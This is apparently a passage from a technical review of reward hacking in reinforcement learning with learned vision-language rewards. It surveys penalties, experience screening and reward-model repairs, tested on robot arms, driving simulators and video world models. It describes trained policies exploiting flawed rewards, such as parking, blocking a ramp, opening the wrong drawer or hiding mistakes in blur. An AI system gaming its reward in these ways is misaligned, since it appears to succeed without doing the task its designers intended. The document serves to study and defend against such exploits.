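$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

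In the example, if we consider only whether the car is parked, it is parked 101 times as often under the second policy as under the first, so the divergence is 100.

Their definition of hacking, which requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the initial policy, leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be that correlation, let $\bar J$ be the discounted average reward per step, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of each reward under the initial policy. Then

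$$\frac{\bar J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - \bar J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{\bar J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \bar J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}\,\right]$$

If the bracket is positive, the true reward has improved. With $r = 0.8$, the square root for the parked car is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so parking would have to raise the average learned reward by more than six standard deviations for the bracket to be positive.

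The training objective follows from the bracket:

$$\bar J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the method, explains that this objective keeps the policy closer to the initial one when the correlation is weaker. The program can't compute the occupancy measures directly, so it trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions visited by the current policy from those visited by the initial one. The classifier's output estimates how much more often the current policy visits a given state and action than the initial policy does, and the program reduces the reward accordingly.

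Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on highway merging, again with average speed as the proxy and commute time as the true objective. Their initial policy imitated a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Initial policy | −2.28 |
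| Chi-squared penalty on states visited | −2.18 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the reward by blocking the ramp. The penalty on states and actions together achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward, the KL penalty on actions achieved 70%, and the penalty on states alone achieved only 7%. The driving experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using some penalty than for penalising visits instead of actions. The case for penalising visits is clearer in the simulation of insulin treatment, where penalties on visits improved on the initial policy but penalties on actions did not.

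These results use the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ gives a starting point, but estimating $r$ also requires the true reward for at least a sample of the initial policy's steps.

The penalty is strongest against behaviour that the initial policy almost never shows. It would do much less to discourage opening the wrong drawers, which the initial policy already did fairly often. If we count only whether an episode ended in a wrong-object failure, an increase in the failure rate from 14% to 25% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 0.1, compared with 100 for the parked car.

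### Screening new experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, don't hold the policy close to an initial one. Their method, MCVL, decides whether the policy should learn from each new experience, meaning one action with its reward and the state that followed. It works in four steps:

1. Compare the reward with the prediction of a model fitted to earlier rewards. If they roughly agree, store the experience without further checks.
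2. Otherwise, make two copies of the learner. Train one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates.
3. Run both resulting policies and estimate their returns.
4. Keep the experience only if the copy trained on it does at least as well as the other.

The estimate in step 3 uses the fitted reward model $\hat R$ for the first $n$ steps and the learner's current Q-value $\hat Q$ for everything after:

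$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n, a_n)$$

The program freezes both models during the comparison, so the new experience can't change the standard used to judge it. If the estimated returns are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the true return of the copy trained on an accepted experience is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the other copy's.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on three continuous-control tasks, each with a planted false bonus. A simulated arm could earn 50 points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A four-legged robot and a running robot could trigger bonuses that imitated sensor faults. The ordinary learning algorithm exploited the bonuses, but MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward over ten runs per task.

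MCVL needs initial data free of hacking, or the fitted models will treat the bonus as normal. Random movements were enough in these three tasks because they rarely triggered the bonuses. The method also needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment to run the two policies, and extra computation for every experience it checks.

MCVL needs clean initial data, which is a serious obstacle with learned visual rewards. The fitted reward model did not predict the planted bonuses, but a similarity score may overrate a parked car from the first frame. The fitted model would then learn to predict that score, and MCVL would store the experience without checking it. The same problem would arise with the drawers, because the initial policy often went for the wrong one and Robometer scored those attempts highly. MCVL is therefore better suited to errors that the policy discovers during training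 than to errors already present in the initial data.

### Labelling outcomes on hardware

On a physical robot, the program can log the learned score and the KL distance automatically, but people usually have to label successes and failures. Labelling 120 attempts at each of four checkpoints requires 480 labels, less than a tenth of the number needed to label every attempt in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs.

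A rise in failures is easy to miss in a small sample. In an early hardware trial, Luo and colleagues ran each policy 40 times. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% with the initial policy to 37.5% after Robometer training, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.22$). By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

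Their later trial is a good model for comparing checkpoints. In each of 120 rounds, the initial policy, a Robometer-trained policy and a control policy made one attempt each in random order, so gradual changes in lighting or wear would affect all three about equally. They reset the drawers to the same positions before every attempt and chose the main comparison before the first attempt. The people who label the videos should also not know which policy they are watching or what score it received. A second camera angle helps when the gripper hides the object.

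If robot time allows only two full evaluations, the engineer should use them on the initial and final policies and save the checkpoints in between. If the final policy is worse than the initial one, those checkpoints can help locate when the problem began.

Estimating how common a failure is requires a random sample of attempts, but also labelling a few of the highest-scoring attempts can reveal a new failure much sooner. In the second drawer study, a handful of videos of such attempts would have shown the problem. The engineer should leave these extra labels out of the failure rate, because the highest-scoring attempts are not typical of the policy.

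## Repairing a reward model that can be exploited

When the check on the initial policy or the training curves reveal a fault, the engineer can change the reward. The right change depends on the fault. A model that cannot distinguish two drawers needs a different repair from one that was trained without examples of failed grasps. Some repairs remove false positives but also make the model miss real successes.

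### Credit for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues found that Robometer rewarded an arm for opening a drawer almost regardless of which drawer it was. Their repair leaves Robometer alone and changes the images it scores. After each attempt in the simulator, the program does the following for each of the eight frames that Robometer will see:

1. It restores the simulator state saved at that frame.
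2. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position. The robot and the named objects stay where they were.
3. It renders the frame again from the same camera.

Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the arm stacked the decoy cube, the new frames show the decoy back on the table and nothing on the wooden block. In the drawer task, re-rendering cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, and that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61.

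In the stacking arrangement where plain Robometer training had raised wrong stacks to 69% of episodes, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as in the control runs trained on the simulator's completion signal.

The benefit carried over to the physical arm, though all the training took place in simulation. Over 120 trials, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for plain Robometer training, and succeeded about as often. The 13.3-point gap has a margin of error of 10 points. Luo and colleagues ran the trials of the re-rendered-reward policies after the others instead of interleaving them, so a change in lighting or wear could have contributed to the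 gap.

Control runs show that the repair depends on the reset. When the program rendered the frames a second time without moving anything back, the three stacking runs ended with 47, 88 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 episodes. The one drawer run ended with 133 wrong-object failures in 512 episodes, up from 72.

Two simpler repairs failed. One set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. This removed the reward from 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, because they had also moved another drawer that far, and training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes. The other subtracted the score that the same video gets with the instruction "open the top drawer". Robometer's score hardly depends on which drawer the instruction names, so the subtraction made the reward worse, with successes averaging about −0.07 and wrong-object failures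 about +0.02.

A classifier trained on outcome labels also worked. In the second drawer study, training on it alone raised success by 15.9 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.1 points. The classifier needs labelled successes and failures for each task. Re-rendering needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can save and restore its state.

Re-rendering also hides damage to the rest of the scene. An arm that opens the middle drawer and drags the upper one out with it earns the same reward as an arm that opens only the middle drawer. With the re-rendered reward, the share of episodes in which the upper drawer moved by more than 20 mm rose by 4.7 percentage points, about the same as with the completion signal, which also ignores the upper drawer. A designer who cares about the other objects has to add a separate penalty. Re-rendering also doesn't correct mistakes about the named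 object, such as a drawer that looks open from the camera's angle but isn't.

### Missing failures in the training data

Most robot recordings show successes, so a reward model trained on them has little basis for recognising failure. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward's training set by turning successful recordings into negative examples. They paired videos with instructions that the videos do not fulfil, including near misses, and cut videos short to show only partial progress. Neither method needs new robot time.

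RoboReward-8B's training did not teach it to identify the object in the drawer task. When Luo and colleagues gave it the instruction "open the top drawer", it rated videos of the middle drawer slightly higher than videos of the top one (4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale). They recommend training on examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Pairs of videos from one cabinet, each scored with both instructions, would suit this training well, because a model that recognises only the opening of a drawer would get half of the scores wrong. None of the work described here has tested this remedy by training a policy.

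Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DenseReward* that a shortened or relabelled success never shows an arm missing its grasp or dropping the object, so they generate such failures in a simulator. A motion planner carries out a pick-and-place task in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place), and the program disturbs one of them. It turns off collision avoidance, shifts the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air, or rotates the gripper in transit until the object falls. Other runs add small random joint movements throughout, or let the arm recover after a collision.

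Each frame gets a progress label between 0 and 1. In a failed run, the label rises until the mistake and then decays. Automatic checks discard runs in which the disturbance did not have its intended effect, for instance when a shifted grasp still caught the object. The simulator produced about 12,500 episodes, including undisturbed successes, and Fang and colleagues added about 14,000 from other sources.

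Adding failures to the training data reduced the model's average error on the progress labels from 0.131 to 0.081. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test recordings contained the same kinds of failure and were labelled by the same rule. Fang and colleagues did not train policies on both versions of the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the failures made the reward harder to hack.

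When they did train policies on DenseReward, they always kept a signal for task completion. On a physical arm, the reward at each step was

$$r_t = -1 + r_t^{\text{model}}$$

and the step that completed the task did not incur the −1. Since the model's score is at most 1, an arm that lingers in a highly rated position can at best earn 0 per step, so it gains nothing by waiting. With DenseReward added, success rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 trials when stacking cups and from 4 to 7 when putting a ball in a basket. Differences of two and three trials could easily be chance. The completion signal also makes these weak tests of hacking, because it limits how much the policy can gain from an error in the model. The named failure types don't include handling the wrong object, so that fault probably remains.

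The best evidence that failure data reduces hacking comes from SOLE-R1, a reward model that policies hacked more often when its training data lacked authentic failures. Schroeder and colleagues created failures in simulation by interrupting expert runs with random actions, after which the run either stopped or returned to the expert's path. They couldn't rerun real recordings with different actions, so they reversed short stretches of video, which made objects appear to move away from the goal.

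For the simulated videos, the progress label combines the distance from the gripper to the object with the distance from the object to its goal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ends of the scale should come from the expert run. If a failed run is rescaled by its own smallest distance, the moment it came closest to success is labeled as complete, and the reward model learns the error the data was meant to remove.

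### A poorly worded instruction

Sometimes a reward model can distinguish finished from unfinished work if its instruction describes the difference more exactly. Demo2Reward, by Gumbsch and colleagues, searches for a better instruction before policy training begins. It needs three to ten successful demonstrations in which a person has marked the frames where the task is complete.

The program cuts each demonstration off at every frame, which yields many clips of unfinished and finished work. A second VLM then looks at a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged. It writes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on

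$$\text{share of unfinished clips scored 0} \; + \; 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips scored 1}$$

Gumbsch and colleagues run the 100-step search ten times per task and keep the best result. With three demonstrations of 100 frames each, this takes up to 300,000 queries to the reward model. Policy training requires no more compute than before.

| Task | Finished clips scored 1, before and after | Unfinished clips scored 1, before and after |
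|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg (Meta-World) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick (Meta-World) | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Pick and place a can (RoboMimic) | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Square nut onto peg (RoboMimic) | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

False positives disappeared on the three tasks that had any, and the stick task still had none. The last row shows the effect of the 0.01 weight, which makes one percentage point of false positives count as much as all the successes together. The instruction chosen for the square nut scores 1.0007, barely more than the 1.0 that an instruction would score if it made the model answer 0 to everything.

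Policies trained on the new instructions still did better on both RoboMimic tasks, which fits the earlier finding that random misses do less harm than reproducible false positives. On Meta-World, success rates improved by up to 40%. On the physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did as well as one trained on the true outcome. In these comparisons the model scored each episode only once, at the end, so they don't show whether a better instruction would also have prevented hacking in the run where the model scored every step and the arm never assembled the nut.

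The zeros in the table come from the demonstrations used to choose the instruction, and all the unfinished clips come from attempts that later succeeded. An arm in training will fail in ways that look quite different. Some of the new instructions are also loose. The instruction for closing a box requires the arm to hold the cover over the box so that it overlaps the top, and tells the model to ignore "incomplete alignment or small gaps". A policy could satisfy that without closing the box.

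Other instructions describe the scene wrongly, such as one that calls a blue stick red because the model perceives it as red. A new camera or a new version of the model could stop such an instruction from working. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the search may overfit if visual conditions change, and suggest using demonstrations from several viewpoints.

### Missing time and context

Rewording doesn't help if the evidence is missing from the images. SOLE-R1 uses a window of recent frames and writes out its reasoning before estimating progress. Schroeder and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 1.2 million written explanations that they had generated from 41,000 robot videos, along with more general examples of spatial and temporal reasoning. Imitation trains the progress estimate only weakly because the number is a small part of each answer. They therefore trained SOLE-R1 itself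 with reinforcement learning next, using a reward that increases as the estimate approaches the correct value.

The model also receives its own previous estimate of progress, so a mistake can carry over from one step to the next. During training, Schroeder and colleagues sometimes withheld that estimate so that the model had to estimate progress without it. This should make it harder for a policy to keep an inflated score.

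The written reasoning seems to help mainly by letting the model register small steps, since the scores became flatter and noisier without it. The model can also guide a pretrained policy that already has some skill. On a long task in a cluttered scene, the model's rewards raised the policy's success rate from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward for completion alone achieved nothing.

The drawback is that a large model has to run throughout training. If it runs less often than the robot acts, the program interpolates between its scores and can miss a brief contact. Schroeder and colleagues also reward the policy for its level of progress at every step, because they tried potential-based shaping and found the simpler reward sufficient. But if success ends the episode, an arm, like the parked car, may collect more reward by waiting near the goal than by finishing. The researchers acknowledge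 that policies can still exploit the model's errors in unfamiliar situations and that the model is no substitute for safety mechanisms on a physical robot.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score the movement between two moments instead of the position reached. They train a model only on successful demonstrations. Given the instruction and the preceding frames, it predicts how the image vector should change over the next few steps. The reward compares that predicted change with what happened. Let $a$ be the cosine between the two changes, and let $m$ be the smaller change divided by the larger, so that $m = 1$ when they are the same size. Before clipping, the reward is

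$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1 - m)$$

A movement of the right size in the right direction earns 1. Half the expected movement earns 0.35, a tenth earns −0.17, and standing still earns about −0.3. Moving the object the wrong way makes $a$ negative, no matter how close the arm is to the goal.

Zhang and colleagues report less reward hacking and better policies, both when the policy learned from its own attempts and when it learned offline from recordings of a real robot. The method needs no examples of failure, but its assessments depend on the prediction. If the demonstrations never show a recovery from a dropped object, the model has to predict a good recovery without an example. Zhang and colleagues also subtract the reward's average on the task before training. A policy that stands still keeps losing reward only if that average is above −0.3.

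The nearest equivalent in driving is the detector in DriveVLM-RL, which calls a large VLM on several frames only when it detects people, two-wheelers or animals. This saves computation but limits the repair, because the large model is not triggered by a stationary lorry, a fallen branch or the policy's own car drifting out of its lane. The large model's analysis of the frames also affects the reward only through the wording of its risk sentence.

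### Noisy credit

Huang, Liu and colleagues found that learned rewards slowed learning in three computer games, and proposed a reward designed to contain fewer false positives. It replaces the continuous similarity score with a yes-or-no signal, using a threshold set from the scores of videos and instructions that match. The agent therefore gets no reward for an event that only vaguely resembles the instruction, whereas the continuous score gave it a little at every step.

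The other part of the repair uses mutual information, which measures how much one event reveals about another. A signal that fires almost everywhere says little about whether the agent followed the instruction, so it should pay little. Suppose a signal always fires on success and also fires in a fraction $f$ of all states. Each firing then carries $\log(1/f)$ nats of information about success:

| Share of states in which the signal fires | Information per firing (nats) |
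|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Huang, Liu and colleagues report that agents learned more efficiently with this reward than with the original scores. The repair suits their games, where an agent could collect small rewards across large parts of a room. It is less effective against rare errors that give large rewards. If the program measures the frequencies only before training, an exploit that was rare then keeps its full value however common it becomes. Updating the frequencies during training would reduce that value, but also the reward for real successes as they became more common.

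With FuRL, Fu and colleagues instead corrected the score during policy training. They left the vision-language model unchanged and trained small additional layers on top of its image and text vectors. These layers learn from comparisons to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones. To find successes, a second policy that learns only from the task reward takes turns controlling the arm within an episode. It can move the arm away from a spot where the similarity score has trapped it, such as the position beside the door handle.

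This gives FuRL an advantage over repairs that end before training starts. When the policy finds a new way to raise the score without succeeding, those attempts enter the data as failures, and the additional layers can learn to rank them lower. However, the method needs a reliable task reward to tell successes from failures, and it can correct little until the arm first succeeds. Fu and colleagues trained policies with it on Meta-World, where it improved on the baseline algorithms.

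### Unsupported claims of success

The general-purpose models in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues often reported successes that the images contradicted. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewards only what the video supports. It trains video world models, which generate a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, rather than robot policies. These models also hack rewards, for example by hiding a mistake behind blur or by generating a video in which almost nothing moves.

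The system first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that it cannot mistake what should happen for what did happen. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the two, looks again at disputed frames, and consults a motion tracker and a model that measures how surprising the video is. The result is a grade for the task ($T$), for physical plausibility ($P$) and for image quality ($V$), each between 0 and 1. These combine into

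$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

A clean, plausible video in which the robot fails completely would still earn 0.3 under this formula. Li and colleagues therefore add a gate that sets the reward to zero when the evidence establishes a failure or something essential cannot be seen. If the system itself malfunctions, training ignores the clip instead of counting it as a zero.

The test of the gate used 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome and 20 that showed real progress. Without the gate but with everything else unchanged, the system gave a positive reward to 48 of the 60. With the gate, it gave a positive reward to none of them, and the number of progress clips that wrongly received zero fell from three to none. With a different underlying model, adding the gate reduced the false positives from 51 to 3.

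The count overstates the change because it treats a reward of 0.05 like a reward of 1. Li and colleagues had also used the same clips while developing 16 versions of the system, and the reference labels came from automatic judgements, not people. When they trained three video models with the full system, scores on a robotics benchmark rose by 0.8 to 3.1 points. The gain can't be credited to the gate, because they compared the results with the models before this training and introduced a new sampling method at the same time.

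On a robot, the same rule would give no reward to an arm that blocks the camera with its gripper, so training would favor leaving the result in view. But where no camera can see the contact, real successes would also earn no reward, and the failure would become signal-limited. The repeated inspection also takes too long to provide a reward at every step, so the system is better suited to judging each attempt once, at the end.

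### Tests under policy training and on fixed recordings

A repair may lower a reward model's error on recorded data but leave the error that a policy will learn to exploit during training. The most useful test is to train policies with and without the repair, keeping everything else the same.

| Repair | Tested by training a policy? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering with unnamed objects reset | Yes, with matched controls, and trials on a physical arm | A simulator that restores saved states |
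| Relabelled and shortened successes (RoboReward) | Yes, but wrong-object failures still rose | Successful recordings |
| Simulated physical failures (DenseReward) | With and without failures: on recordings only | A simulator and a motion planner |
| Failure videos and written reasoning (SOLE-R1) | Yes, removing each in turn | A large training set and a large model during training |
| Rewritten instruction (Demo2Reward) | Yes, in simulation and on a physical arm | Three to ten labelled demonstrations |
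| Predicted successful change (Dream2Reward) | Yes, online and offline | Successful demonstrations |
| Detector and multi-frame VLM (DriveVLM-RL) | Yes, in CARLA | A list of objects that trigger the VLM |
| Threshold and mutual information | Yes, in computer games | Matching videos and instructions |
| Fine-tuned similarity (FuRL) | Yes, with the task reward | A task reward and some successes |
| Evidence gate (Reward as an Agent) | The gate alone: on recordings only | Repeated queries to a large model |

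The evidence is clearest for re-rendering, because Luo and colleagues counted the failures it was meant to remove and ran the control without the reset. Most of the other policy tests measure success rates, which can rise because of less hacking, a stronger signal or both, and can rise even when wrong-object failures increase. The SOLE-R1 experiments go further than most because they separate high perceived success from weak signals.

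### What could carry over to driving

Re-rendering works in CARLA only if the program can restore the whole scene, and it is impossible on a real road. Even in the simulator, it is not obvious what to re-render, because a driver is not told to act on one object and leave another alone. In driving, the misplaced credit comes from scenes that look good whatever the car does. A program could render the view the car would have had if it had stayed where it was a few seconds earlier, and subtract that view's score from the actual view's score. On an empty road the two scores would nearly cancel, so parking and driving would both earn almost nothing, and the task reward would have to provide the reason to move.

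Failure data carries over more easily. A simulator can produce any number of crashes, lane departures and needless stops, and it records the speed and position of every car, so labeling takes little work. Qu and colleagues left out the steps before collisions when they fine-tuned CLIP, so an obvious first experiment would be to restore those steps and give them low scores. Needless stops have to be shown as short videos or with the speed written into the prompt, because a single frame of a stopped car looks like a frame of a moving one.

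For the same reason, searching for better wording can fix only part of the problem. A search might have revealed that VLM-RL's sentences mention collisions but not road edges. However, a still image doesn't show speed, whatever the wording. The search would also need clips of bad driving, because a drive has no moment of completion that separates good frames from bad ones.

The mutual-information weighting addresses the parked car more directly. If "the road is clear" fits 90% of frames, a match gives little information about how the car is being driven and should earn little reward, while a match with a rare collision scene should count heavily. An evidence gate is harder to adapt. In a robot task that is scored once at the end, zero means "no credit", but in driving the effect of a zero depends on what the other steps earn. A stretch of zeros in fog penalizes driving there if ordinary steps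 earn a positive reward, and encourages it if they earn a negative one.

Scoring the change between two moments seems best suited to driving, because it penalises standing still where an expert would have moved on. It could also leave a stop behind a bus unpenalised, since experts stop there too. Its weakness is that the prediction relies on the car's history. In recorded drives, a car that has been stationary for several seconds is usually waiting for something and usually stays stationary in the next frame. A model trained on such drives may predict no movement for any car that has already stopped, and so reward it for staying parked. An engineer can test for this before training any policy by scoring recordings of a car parked on an empty road.
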